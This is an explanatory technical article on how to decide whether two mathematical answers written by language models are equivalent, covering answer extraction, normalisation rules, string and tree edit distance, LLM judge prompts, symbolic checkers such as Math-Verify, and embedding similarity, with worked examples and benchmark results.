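# How to check whether two mathematical expressions written by language models are equivalent

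## What it means for two mathematical answers to be equal

Answer checking is the task of deciding whether two mathematical answers mean the same thing. It matters for language models because they write mathematics as free text, so the same number can appear as 1/2, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}` or "one half", which a computer stores as four different strings of characters.

Any software that scores or trains language models on mathematics needs a checker, a program or model that takes two answers and returns "equal", "not equal" or "undecided". Some checkers compare characters. Others use a computer algebra system, such as SymPy, Mathematica or Maple, which manipulates formulas exactly. Others are language models prompted or trained to output whether two answers match, usually called LLM (large language model) judges.

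Whether a checker is right depends on what "equal" means, and research groups differ on that far more than one would expect in mathematics. Most discussion, however, is about which of these tools to use.

### Where the question comes up

The most familiar case is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a stored reference answer for each. The checker compares the model's answers with the reference answers, and the score is the share that match, so the checker's mistakes directly affect the score. In one problem from the physics benchmark PHYBench, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope tied around them and a fourth ball on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. A model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, yet PHYBench's grader, which scores answers by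 how many edits separate two expressions, gave the model zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-graders caught the mistake.

Rejecting an equivalent answer in this way is a false negative, and accepting an answer that is not equivalent is a false positive. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. A checker that accepts only character-for-character matches will have high precision but low recall. Coverage is the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict, which matters because many tools return none when they cannot parse the input.

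A checker's mistakes matter more during training, because reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained models that write and run code while they solve a problem. An answer that the software library Math-Verify marks as correct earns 1 point plus a bonus for using code. The bonus is 0.1 plus 0.01 for each run, up to a maximum of 1. An attempt on a hard problem involves about 27 runs, so a correct one earns 1.37. If the checker fails to recognise the correct answer, the same attempt earns nothing, and the model is trained as if it had failed.

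Majority voting, as described in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026), draws N answers to one problem and returns the most frequent. It needs a checker even when no reference answer exists, because counting requires knowing which answers are the same. Suppose seven samples contain 1/2 twice, 0.5 twice and 2/3 three times. If the checker treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, one half wins by four votes to three; otherwise, two thirds wins. Under the rule in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) for MATH, a dataset of competition problems, `\frac{1}{2}` and `\frac12` are the same answer but 0.5 is a different one, and the rule comes with a warning that it may mislabel equivalent forms.

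Equation discovery, in which a model proposes the formula behind a set of measurements, also needs equivalence checks, though less obviously. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 such problems with known formulas, so that proposed formulas can be compared with the true ones. Its criterion for a match is quite different from a benchmark grader's, as the pairs below will show.

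### Same tree, same value

Software that handles formulas stores each one as an expression tree. The operation that someone would carry out last sits at the root, and its inputs hang below it as branches, down to single numbers and letters. Here are the trees for (x+1)² and x²+2x+1:

```
(x+1)^2            x^2 + 2x + 1

power              sum
├─ sum             ├─ power
│  ├─ x            │  ├─ x
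│  └─ 1            │  └─ 2
└─ 2               ├─ product
                   │  ├─ 2
                   │  └─ x
                   └─ 1
```

Two expressions f and g are structurally equal if their trees are the same. They are equivalent on a domain D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. The two expressions above are equivalent on the real numbers but not structurally equal.

The difference confuses many users of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its `==` operator performs what SymPy's tutorial calls "exact structural equality testing". SymPy tidies expressions before comparing them, so x+x and −(−2x) both become 2x, as the SymPy FAQ explains. But it does not expand products, so a(1+b) and a+ab compare as different. SymPy's *Development Tips* recommend testing mathematical equality by subtracting one expression from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to 0.

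Five pairs of expressions cover most of what can go right and wrong.

| Pair | First | Second | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x+1)² | x²+2x+1 | equal |
| B | x²+2x+1 | x²−2x+1 | not equal |
| C | T = 2π√(L/g) | g = 4π²L/T² | one relation, for positive quantities |
| D | √(x²) | x | equal only for x ≥ 0 |
| E | e^((ln x − 2 ln 2)/2) | √x/2 | equal for x > 0 |

Pair A is the easy case for a person. Multiplying out (x+1)(x+1) gives x²+x+x+1.

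The two expressions in pair B differ by a single sign. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4x, which is zero only at x = 0. At x = 1, their values are 4 and 0. The expressions in pair B look much more alike than those in pair A, which is a problem for any method that judges equivalence by appearance.

Pair C is the formula for a pendulum, where T is the time of one swing there and back, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Squaring the first equation gives T² = 4π²L/g, and swapping T² with g gives the second equation. Conversely, solving the second equation for T gives T = ±2π√(L/g), and the condition that T is positive removes the minus sign. Two equations are equivalent when they have the same solutions within the stated domain, and here the same positive values of T, L and g satisfy both. The right-hand sides alone are not equal. For a pendulum one metre long, with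 g at 9.8, one is about 2.0 and the other is 9.8, so a checker that compares only the right-hand sides will wrongly reject the pair. Pairs like C are common in equation discovery, because Shojaee and colleagues made 111 of their problems by solving known physics equations for a different variable. Where the new form contained a square root or a denominator that ruled out some inputs, they removed the data points outside its domain.

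In pair D, the sign √ by convention means the non-negative root, so √(x²) is the absolute value of x. At x = −3, the first expression gives 3 and the second gives −3. The two expressions are equal if x is a length but not if x can be any real number, and you cannot tell from the expressions alone which case applies.

The expressions in pair E look the least alike, and showing that they match takes three steps. The exponent splits into (ln x)/2 − ln 2. Then e^((ln x)/2) is √x, and e^(−ln 2) is 1/2. Their product is √x/2. The expressions differ at x = 0, where the second is 0 and the first is undefined because ln 0 does not exist. If the problem allows x = 0, a strict reader has to reject the pair because of that one point. Most teachers would accept it, and either policy is defensible as long as someone has chosen it deliberately.

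### From a response to a verdict

A checker that works on whole responses has three stages: extraction, parsing, and comparison. For example, a response might end with `\boxed{\frac{\sqrt{x}}{2}}`, written in LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use for typesetting. The `\boxed` command draws a frame around the final answer. The checker extracts the string `\frac{\sqrt{x}}{2}`, parses it into a tree with division at the root and √x and 2 below it, and compares that tree with the reference answer's tree. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the Math-Verify library extracts the expressions, a LaTeX parser converts them into symbolic form, and SymPy compares them.

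The comparing stage often runs several tests in a row. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses a typical sequence. It first normalises both answers, rewriting them in a standard spelling, and compares the text. If both answers are real numbers, it then compares them numerically with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. As a last resort, software simplifies the difference of the two expressions and accepts a result of zero. Running the fastest tests first is sensible, but any test can accept an answer, so the whole sequence is at least as permissive as its most permissive test. For example, 355/113 differs from π by less than 3×10⁻⁷, so if the parser reads both as numbers, this sequence accepts 355/113 as π without running the exact symbolic test.

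A stage can also fail, so the checker needs a rule for handling failures. *Auditing the Judge* counts a response with no boxed answer as wrong, while Iwase and colleagues leave it out of the vote. Both rules suit their purpose, because a benchmark that skipped unreadable answers would overstate the accuracy of models that write them, whereas a vote still works without a few responses. The checker also needs a rule for when a later stage can't reach a verdict.

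### Judges that contradict each other

The instructions that researchers give to LLM judges are the clearest evidence that what counts as "equal" is a choice. They are written in plain English, so anyone can see which answers should be treated as equal, though judges may not follow them reliably. Below are five such prompts and their rules on two questions.

| Prompt | What the judge compares | Renamed variable | Decimal against exact value |
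|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | a guessed code output with the real one | equal | equal if within 1.0 |
| Ebouky and colleagues | final answers to MATH problems | not equal | equal within a "reasonable" tolerance |
| Sheng and colleagues | best constants in inequalities | no rule | not equal |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad, in Iwase and colleagues | answers to science problems | no rule | equal within rounding to one decimal place |
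| MathArena, in Iwase and colleagues | answers to competition problems | no rule | equal only if the value is exactly the same |

The second row comes from *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025). The third comes from *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the INEQMATH benchmark.

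Rounding produces the sharpest conflict. Sheng and colleagues give their judge the pair 2π and 6.28318530718 as an example of answers that are not equivalent, although the two numbers differ by less than a trillionth. They also list √(3/2) and 3/(2√2) as unequal, and these are different numbers, about 1.22 and 1.06. Both pairs count as equal under the rule of Luo and colleagues, which allows a difference of 1.0. That rule also has the judge convert percentages to decimals first, so any two probabilities match, even 50% and 90%.

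Luo and colleagues use that prompt to prepare training data, and they grade final answers with Math-Verify. One model rewrites a written solution by inserting code and guessing what the code would print. The real output then replaces the guess, and the judge decides whether the surrounding text still makes sense. A loose tolerance is reasonable there, though a tolerance of 1.0 regardless of the size of the numbers is hard to defend. Sheng and colleagues need a strict check because their problems ask for the exact best constant in an inequality, and a decimal is often a sign that the model found the constant by trying numbers.

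Graders with the same purpose can also apply different standards. Ebouky and colleagues and MathArena both grade final answers to competition mathematics, but an answer of 6.28318 where the reference is 2π would be right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Geometry graders differ too. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) treats numbers within 0.02 of each other as the same and matches √2 with 1.414. One of its prompt's examples also matches 198/7 with 20√2. These cannot be equal, because 198/7 is rational and 20√2 is irrational, and a student who wrote one for the other has probably made a mistake. *MathReal* (2025) matches π with 3.14 only when the problem explicitly allows approximation.

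Tolerances also cause a problem for majority voting. Two answers that each match a third may not match each other, which cannot happen with exact equality. With a tolerance of 1.0, the answer 0 matches 0.9 and 0.9 matches 1.8, but 0 does not match 1.8. If three samples return these values, the number of groups depends on which answer the program processes first.

The FrontierScience-Olympiad prompt accepts "a numerical number within 1 decimal place rounding of the reference answer" and gives 6.69 and 6.7 as an example. The rule is harmless for numbers of that size. Read literally, though, it also makes 0.04 match 0.01, because both round to 0.0, even though one is four times the other. Perhaps the rule was meant to refer to the last significant digit. A relative tolerance, such as one per cent of the reference answer, would avoid this ambiguity.

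The dispute over variable names is partly about examples. Luo and colleagues tell the judge that f(x) = x² and g(y) = y² are equivalent, which is correct because the letter in a function's definition is only a placeholder. Ebouky and colleagues tell theirs that x²+2x+1 and y²+2y+1 are not equivalent, which is also correct if x and y are quantities in the problem. The two examples are consistent, but the first appears under the general heading of variable renaming, and a judge that applies it as a general rule will also accept the two polynomials as equivalent. A judge has to read the problem to tell the cases apart, and the prompt of Ebouky and colleagues contains only the two expressions.

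### What else a specification has to settle

Units raise a smaller version of the same problem. Ebouky and colleagues give units the benefit of the doubt, so 72 degrees matches 72, and 64 matches 64 square feet. Their examples cover only missing units, leaving the judge to decide whether 64 square metres should match 64 square feet. Luo and colleagues instead have the judge convert to a common unit first, which handles wrong units but doesn't specify how to treat missing ones.

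These prompts give little attention to the domain, although pairs C, D and E all depend on it. Luo and colleagues, however, require their judge to reject a transformation that changes the domain in a way that affects the conclusion, such as by introducing a division by zero. Symbolic tools also have trouble with domains, and no tool can supply one that the problem doesn't state.

Sometimes the question asks for a particular form. If the task is to factorise x²+2x+1, then (x+1)² is a correct answer and x²+2x+1 only repeats the question, although the two expressions (pair A) are equal by any algebraic test. A checker for such a task must test for equivalence and also check a condition on the expression tree, for example that its root is a power or a product. The MATH rule that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different makes the opposite error, because it requires a particular form when the question doesn't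 ask for one.

Sheng and colleagues also require their judge to answer False if getting from one algebraic form to the other takes several non-obvious steps, or if the judge cannot conclusively prove the equivalence. This rule mixes whether the answers are equal with whether the judge can show it. Pair E takes three steps, and whether they are obvious depends on the reader. The rule lowers the risk of false positives but raises the risk of false negatives on the pairs where a judge's help would be most useful. A third verdict is the cleaner solution. The judge prompt in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, allows "Uncertain" as well as "Correct" and "Incorrect".

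Two correct antiderivatives of the same function can differ by a constant. For example, sin²x and −cos²x are both antiderivatives of sin 2x, and they differ by 1 because sin²x + cos²x = 1. If one is the reference answer, a check for strict equality rejects the other. For indefinite integrals, the specification therefore has to allow a constant difference and state whether a missing "+ C" is an error.

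Equation discovery uses a much looser standard. Shojaee and colleagues have GPT-4o compare the proposed formula with the true one after removing parameters and constants. The field treats finding a formula's shape and fitting its numbers as separate achievements, and the researchers measure the numerical fit on its own. If the coefficients count as parameters, x²+2x+1 and x²−2x+1 (pair B) both reduce to the shape ax²+bx+c, so the one pair in the table that is plainly not equal becomes a match. That result is correct under this rule, where "equal" means having the same shape.

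When an answer has several parts, the grader must decide whether their order matters. The grading prompt for IMO-AnswerBench, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), ignores order unless the problem specifies an ordered tuple, so {1, 2} matches {2, 1}. The prompt in *HLE-Verified* only has the judge consider the ordering, without making clear when it matters. Brackets don't reliably show whether order matters, since (1, 2) may be a point, an open interval or a careless way to list two solutions. Graders also differ on partial credit: a point with one correct coordinate out of two gets 0.5 in *MathReal* and 0 under the IMO-AnswerBench prompt.

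Problem writers can remove much of this work. Under the guidelines in *FrontierScience* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of that name, they should write questions whose answer is a single numeric or algebraic expression, define all its variables, and specify sign conventions and the exact unit with its symbol. They should also name the quantity they want, as in "find an expression for E, the energy", so that a model's answer has the same left-hand side as the reference.

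### A checklist for the specification

Before choosing a tool, write down:

1. The domain of every variable, including whether edge points such as x = 0 count.
2. Whether a decimal may stand for an exact value, and if so the tolerance, relative or absolute.
3. Which letters are fixed by the problem and which the model may rename.
4. The unit, and what happens when it is missing or different.
5. Any required form, such as factorised or fully simplified.
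6. Which constants may differ: an integration constant, fitted parameters, or none.
7. Whether order matters in answers with several parts, and whether half an answer earns anything.
8. What the program does with an answer that it cannot extract, parse or decide.

Then try the specification on pairs D and E. If two colleagues reading it give different verdicts, it is not finished.

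## Extracting the answer and comparing the text

The simplest checker looks for the final answer in a response and tests whether it matches the reference answer character for character. When it rejects a correct answer, it has often failed to find that answer in the response.

### Finding the answer

A response can run to thousands of words and contain dozens of numbers, so the prompt normally asks for the final answer in a set place, such as inside a `\boxed` command, on a last line beginning "Answer:" or after a fixed phrase. The extractor is the code that copies the answer from that place.

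MATH marks final answers with `\boxed{}`. The Python file *HRA / llama /inference /util.py*, from a public model repository, finds the last `\boxed` in the response and then counts braces, adding one for each opening brace and subtracting one for each closing brace, until the count returns to zero. Counting is necessary because answers can contain braces. In `\boxed{\frac{\sqrt{x}}{2}}`, a pattern that stopped at the first closing brace would return `\frac{\sqrt{x`. If the response breaks off before the braces close, the code returns nothing. If a model puts two solutions in two boxes, the code keeps only the second.

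You can measure how much the results depend on the extractor by running several extractors over the same saved responses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) does this with the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after four hash signs (GSM8K's own marker) | 1,159 | 87.87% |
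| Phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign, then the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The hash rule missed responses whose final value was not at the marker. The phrase rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic. Taking the last number worked best here, but Verma warns against generalising from that. For example, the rule extracts 7 from "She has 18 eggs left after 7 days".

An extractor can't help if the model never reaches its answer. When Verma capped responses at 256 tokens (word fragments), 59.2% of them hit the cap and the score was 51.55%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit it and the score was 93.18%.

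A model may also not follow the answer format given in the prompt. The grader released with *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for reinforcement learning, searches the last 300 characters of a response for "Answer:" and extracts the rest of that line. Qwen3-4B often puts the answer on the next line, as a displayed formula. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) reports that, on problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC, this model scored 6.28% under the original grader and 24.34% once the extractor could read displayed formulas, with the comparison rule unchanged. Under the original grader, several smaller models being trained to imitate Qwen3-4B appeared to outperform it.

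In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues counted the responses in which a model boxed the correct answer but the "Answer:" extractor missed it. These made up 18.1% of all responses from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 2.7% from the 32-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was better at following an unfamiliar instruction. Crediting the missed answers raised the small model's score from 35.6% to 53.7%, still well below its score when the prompt asked for a box. Sang and colleagues suspect that the "Answer:" instruction makes the models reason worse. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it, because answers to the two prompts were also compared under different rules.

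A sensible extractor tries several patterns, the most specific first. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for the hash marker, then a box, then "the answer is", and finally the last number. This leaves fewer than 0.1% of responses without an extracted answer. On MATH, most failures came from responses without a box, and few came from the parser. A low failure rate doesn't prove that the extractor finds the right text, though. For example, the phrase rule in Verma's test nearly always returned something because it also fell back on the last number.

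A small error in the search pattern that extracts the answer can cause grading mistakes that go unnoticed. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) tells the model to end with "The final answer is" and the answer, but its pattern, as printed, stops at the first full stop, so it would extract 3 from "The final answer is 3.14". The checker would then reject 3.14 when it is correct and accept it when the reference answer is 3.

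### Exact match and the MATH rule list

The strictest comparison accepts only identical strings. Petersen, Schubotz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Machine Translation for Mathematical Formulae* that it treats `E=mc^2` and `E=mc^{2}` as different, although they print the same. Such mismatches hardly affected their own results because a program had generated all their LaTeX. Braces caused only 0.4% of the failures in one of their two translation tasks, and all of those were real errors. Exact match works when all the expressions come from one source, which is not the case when comparing answers from different language models.

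Normalisation tries to give equivalent answers a single spelling. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wrote the reference answers to fixed rules, with probabilities as simplified fractions, 5x instead of 5*x, and polynomials in decreasing powers. Their grader also ignores spaces, treats `\frac` and `\dfrac` as the same and makes units optional. They argued that these rules make answers unique, so exact match is enough, and that the rules cover nearly all the ways answers can be equivalent in practice.

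Many later graders copied and extended this rule list. The table shows what the string rules in *HRA / llama /inference /util.py* do to six ways of writing one half. It leaves out the further test for equality that this version adds.

| Answer as written | After the rules | Same string as `\frac{1}{2}`? |
|---|---|---|
| `\dfrac12` | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes |
| `1/2` | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes |
| `x = .5` | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes |
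| `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` | `(\frac{1}{2})` | no |
| `\frac{2}{4}` | `\frac{2}{4}` | no |
| `50\%` | `50` | no |

The third row works because a rule replaces the exact string 0.5 with the fraction 1/2. No such rule exists for 0.25, so it never matches 1/4. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that factors may come in any order, but no rule in this copy reorders anything.

Some of the rules are too loose. Deleting the percent sign treats 50% as equal to 50, and deleting units accepts answers with the wrong units. The rule that drops a short left-hand side helps match "x = 5" with "5", but it also matches "x = 5" with "y = 5". These errors are probably rare on MATH, where the problem usually fixes the unit and the variable, but people reuse the rules on other data.

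The string rules return "not equal" for all five pairs from the previous section. They drop "T =" and "g =" from pair C, but the remaining text still differs, and they change nothing important in the other pairs. The verdict is right for pair B, wrong for A, C and E, and right or wrong for D depending on the domain.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, gives a longer list of rules. They delete words such as "dollars", "mph" and "feet", and keep only what follows the last equals sign. The equals-sign rule reduces the plane 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, and every other equation that ends in "= 0", to 0. Because the grader normalises the reference answer too, any wrong plane in this form would match the right one.

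After normalising, the Minerva grader also compared the two answers with SymPy. This raised measured accuracy on MATH by only about one percentage point over string matching, for example from 26.5% to 27.6% for the 62-billion-parameter model. In 2022, this suggested that string matching with careful normalisation rules was nearly sufficient.

### Scoring how similar two strings are

If identical strings are too much to ask, a checker could accept strings that are close enough. The usual measure is edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters that turns one string into the other. *MathNet* (2024), which deals with reading printed formulas, divides it by the length of the longer string to get a score between 0 and 1:

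similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

Here is pair A, with each formula typed on one line. In the bottom row, "i" marks an insertion and "r" a replacement:

```
(x+1)^2       _  (  x  +  1  )  ^  2
x^2+2x+1      x  ^  2  +  2  x  +  1
edit          i  r  r     r  r  r  r
```

Turning (x+1)^2 into the equivalent x^2+2x+1 takes at least seven single-character edits. The longer string has eight characters, so the similarity is 1 − 7/8 = 0.125. Changing x^2+2x+1 to x^2-2x+1, which is not equivalent, takes one edit, so the similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

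The equal pair therefore scores 0.125 and the unequal pair 0.875. A checker that accepts scores above a threshold can't accept the equal pair without also accepting the unequal one. Accepting low scores instead would reject identical strings, which score 1. The problem is worse for longer formulas, because one wrong sign in a formula of 100 characters leaves a similarity of 0.99, while a correct rearrangement can change almost every character. Edit distance only counts how many characters changed, and whether the value changed depends on which ones.

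BLEU, a score from machine translation, has the same problem. It looks at runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the output and finds the share of each that also appears in the reference. With p₁ to p₄ for these shares, the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. *Image Over Text* (2024) gives the general form with adjustable weights. Treating each character as a token, pair B has shares of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, whose fourth root is 0.5. Pair A has no run of four characters in common, so p₄ is 0 and the whole score is 0, unless the software adds a small correction for empty counts. *MathNet* likewise found that BLEU behaves badly on short expressions.

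Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, compared both measures with human judgment. Thirty raters gave 750 scores to 250 pairs, each consisting of an original formula and the version that software had read from a PDF. The correlation between the human scores and either text measure was about zero. Horn and Keuper deliberately made the sample hard by removing pairs that two other automatic methods both scored as perfect. Including easy pairs would probably have raised the correlation, but a similarity score is needed only for the harder ones.

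#### Comparing trees instead of strings

Tree edit distance counts the node edits needed to turn one expression tree into another. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, divides this count by the total number of nodes in both trees, so identical trees score 0. Comparing trees removes differences in spacing, redundant brackets and LaTeX commands, but not differences in algebraic form. Without simplification, the trees in pair A have five and eight nodes, so at least three edits separate them and the distance is at least 3/13, or 0.23. The trees in pair B have eight nodes each and differ in one (2 against −2), so their distance is 1/16, or 0.06, and pair B still looks closer.

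The remedy is to rewrite both trees in a standard form before measuring the distance, as *ERBench* does. *L2G-SR* (2026), a system that searches for formulas, gives examples with the distance divided by the size of the reference tree. The distance between (x+y)² and x²+2xy+y² is 9/11, and it drops to 0 once software multiplies out the square. The distance between sin(x+y) and cos(x+y), which are different functions, is 1/4 with or without this expansion. Without it, the wrong formula therefore scores much better than the right one.

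*L2G-SR* also replaces every number with the same generic leaf, so pairs A and B both have distance 0. This matches the standard in equation discovery, which compares only the shapes of expressions.

Tree distance is more useful for partial credit. *PHYBench* (2025) uses SymPy to put both answers into a standard form, then counts the edits between their trees. It reports that 500 problems scored this way are as effective at distinguishing models as 1,500 problems marked right or wrong. The score still depends on SymPy finding the same form for equivalent answers, and this grader gave a correct answer zero in the rope problem in the previous section.

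### Re-grading 3,751 models

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows the combined effect of these failures. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ranked open models on its Open LLM Leaderboard using several tests, including 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. The prompt gave five worked examples, and models had to finish with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", a phrase from Minerva. The old grader extracted the answer from that phrase, parsed it with SymPy and compared it with the reference. In February 2025 the company switched to Math-Verify and re-graded all 3,751 submitted models. Its examples show the old grader failing at extraction, parsing and comparison.

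| Stage | What the model wrote | Old grader |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | So it's `\frac{1}{9}` | found no answer |
| Extraction | Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars | found no answer |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, after the required phrase | read it as 0 |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | could not read it |
| Comparison | k = 1, where the reference is 1 | not equal |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4}, where the reference is {1, 4} | not equal |

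Models gained 61 problems on average, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. On the overall leaderboard, which combines all the tests, the top four kept their places, but many models climbed 200 places or more. Some gains are not clear corrections. For example, Math-Verify accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is right only if the specification allows decimals.

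Hugging Face doesn't say how much of the gain came from extraction and how much from comparison. It attributes the DeepSeek result to extraction, because those models usually box their answers and the old grader couldn't read boxes. It attributes the largest gains by subject, 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, to better handling of sets and matrices, which is a matter of parsing and comparison. But some models gained nearly 90 points in those subjects, so the old grader must have rejected almost everything they wrote, and it's hard to believe that nearly all of those answers were sets or matrices. Extraction probably explains these extreme cases, while the average gain could have come from either extraction or comparison.

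### Three scorers on the same outputs

The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (May 2026) gives the split that the leaderboard post lacks. It scores the same responses from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, eight per problem, in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the models tend to box their answers. The first scorer looks only for the "Answer:" line and compares normalised text. The second does the same but uses the boxed answer if that line is missing. The third, Math-Verify, uses its own extractor and compares answers with SymPy. MATH-500 is a set of 500 MATH problems.

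| Model and test | "Answer:" line, text | Line or box, text | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

On MATH-500, extracting the boxed answer adds 59.60 points for the smaller model, and switching to Math-Verify adds another 18.20. For the larger model, the gains are 36.68 and 22.80. The post attributes all of the second gain to symbolic comparison, with examples such as 2√2 for √8 and x²−2x+1 for (x−1)², the same kind of rewriting as in pair A.

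That slightly overstates the effect of comparison, because Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. AIME answers are whole numbers, so comparing them takes almost no algebra, yet Math-Verify still adds between 1.25 and 3.33 points in the AIME rows. If extraction adds a similar amount on MATH-500, comparison still accounts for about 15 points on the smaller model.

That is far more than the one point that SymPy added for Minerva in 2022. Part of the reason may be that Minerva's prompt included four worked examples, which showed the model how to write its answers, and that its developers built their list of rules by inspecting the models' output. Models now answer in the style they learned in training. They also solve many more of the problems, so there are more correct answers that a checker could wrongly reject.

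Training can change that style, which makes comparisons between models risky. The post also scores Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 before and after 100 steps of training to write shorter solutions. The score rises from 18.55% to 84.97% with the "Answer:" scorer and from 78.15% to 85.70% with the scorer that has the box fallback, but falls from 96.35% to 93.00% with Math-Verify.

The change was mostly in the format. The trained model often wrote a bare "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify's default settings miss these lines when the answer is a word or a fraction in LaTeX without dollar signs. A second pass over the "Answer:" lines recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses and brought the score to 96.23%, almost exactly its starting value.

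### When plain text is enough

Comparing text is enough when there is only one reasonable way to write each correct answer. Whole numbers are the obvious case, and in the AIME rows above a more elaborate comparison adds little. The answer format also has to be fixed, because on AIME 2025 reading the wrong part of the response cut Qwen3-8B's score from 65.42% to 2.92%.

Dataset builders can rewrite problems so that the answers are easy to check. To avoid errors from formula parsers, *DAPO* turned the answers of its 17,000 training problems into integers. When an answer had the form (a+√b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a+b+c. For (1+√5)/2, the new answer is 1+5+2 = 8.

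The trick has two drawbacks. The same number can also be written as (2+√20)/4, which gives 26, so the new question has to specify the simplest form. The wrong answer (2+√3)/3 also gives 8, so a model can be rewarded for a wrong expression. Such coincidences should be rare, and for training they are probably preferable to a parser that fails on a tenth of the correct answers.

Before relying on text comparison, it helps to run the extractor on real responses from every model you plan to compare and read a sample of the ones marked wrong. Verma recommends checking against hand-labelled examples that include intermediate numbers, several boxes, units and broken formatting. If some correct answers were rejected, the text test can still serve as a fast first step, with a match counted as "equal" and a mismatch as "undecided" and passed to a stronger check.

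## Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and gives similar texts nearby vectors. Edit distance put the unequal pair B closer than the equal pair A because it only compares characters. Vectors that captured what a formula means would avoid that mistake. Whether existing models produce such vectors depends on their training.

### Cosine similarity and what the vectors record

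The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here d is the number of entries and ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + a_d²) is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A checker built on this measure treats two answers as equivalent when their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

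Many embedding models learn from which texts occur together. Krstovski and Blei (2018), in *Equation Embeddings*, applied the idea to formulas in its simplest form. Most equations in scientific papers appear only once, so they treated each equation as a rare word and learned its vector from the words around it, in a window of up to 16. The model estimates the probability that equation e appears among the words w₁ to wₙ as

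p = σ(ρ · (α₁ + … + αₙ))

where ρ is the vector for e, α₁ to αₙ are the vectors for the words, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training moves ρ until p is high for the words that really surround the equation. The symbols inside the equation don't enter the formula at all. An equation for a layer of a neural network therefore lands near other such equations, which is useful for searching the literature and no help in checking an answer. If textbooks discuss x²+2x+1 and x²−2x+1 in the same chapters, the two get similar vectors.

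In a second version, Krstovski and Blei split each equation into small groups of symbols, learned a vector for each group and averaged the vectors. Changing one sign in a long formula changes this average only a little. Current embedding models process the whole formula with a large neural network, but they are still trained mostly to place related texts, such as a question and its answer, close together.

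Bleckmann and Tschisgale (2025), in *Handling Symbolic Language in Student Texts*, tested how well six embedding models handle formulas. They took 100 symbolic expressions from German students' physics answers and paired each with a correct reading in words and an incorrect one. For "V=AXT", these were "velocity equals acceleration times time" and "velocity is constant". They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct pair scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.73, and the other five models ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. As a control, they compared every formula with the phrase "apple pie recipe". Three of the six models didn't score this phrase noticeably lower than the physics readings.

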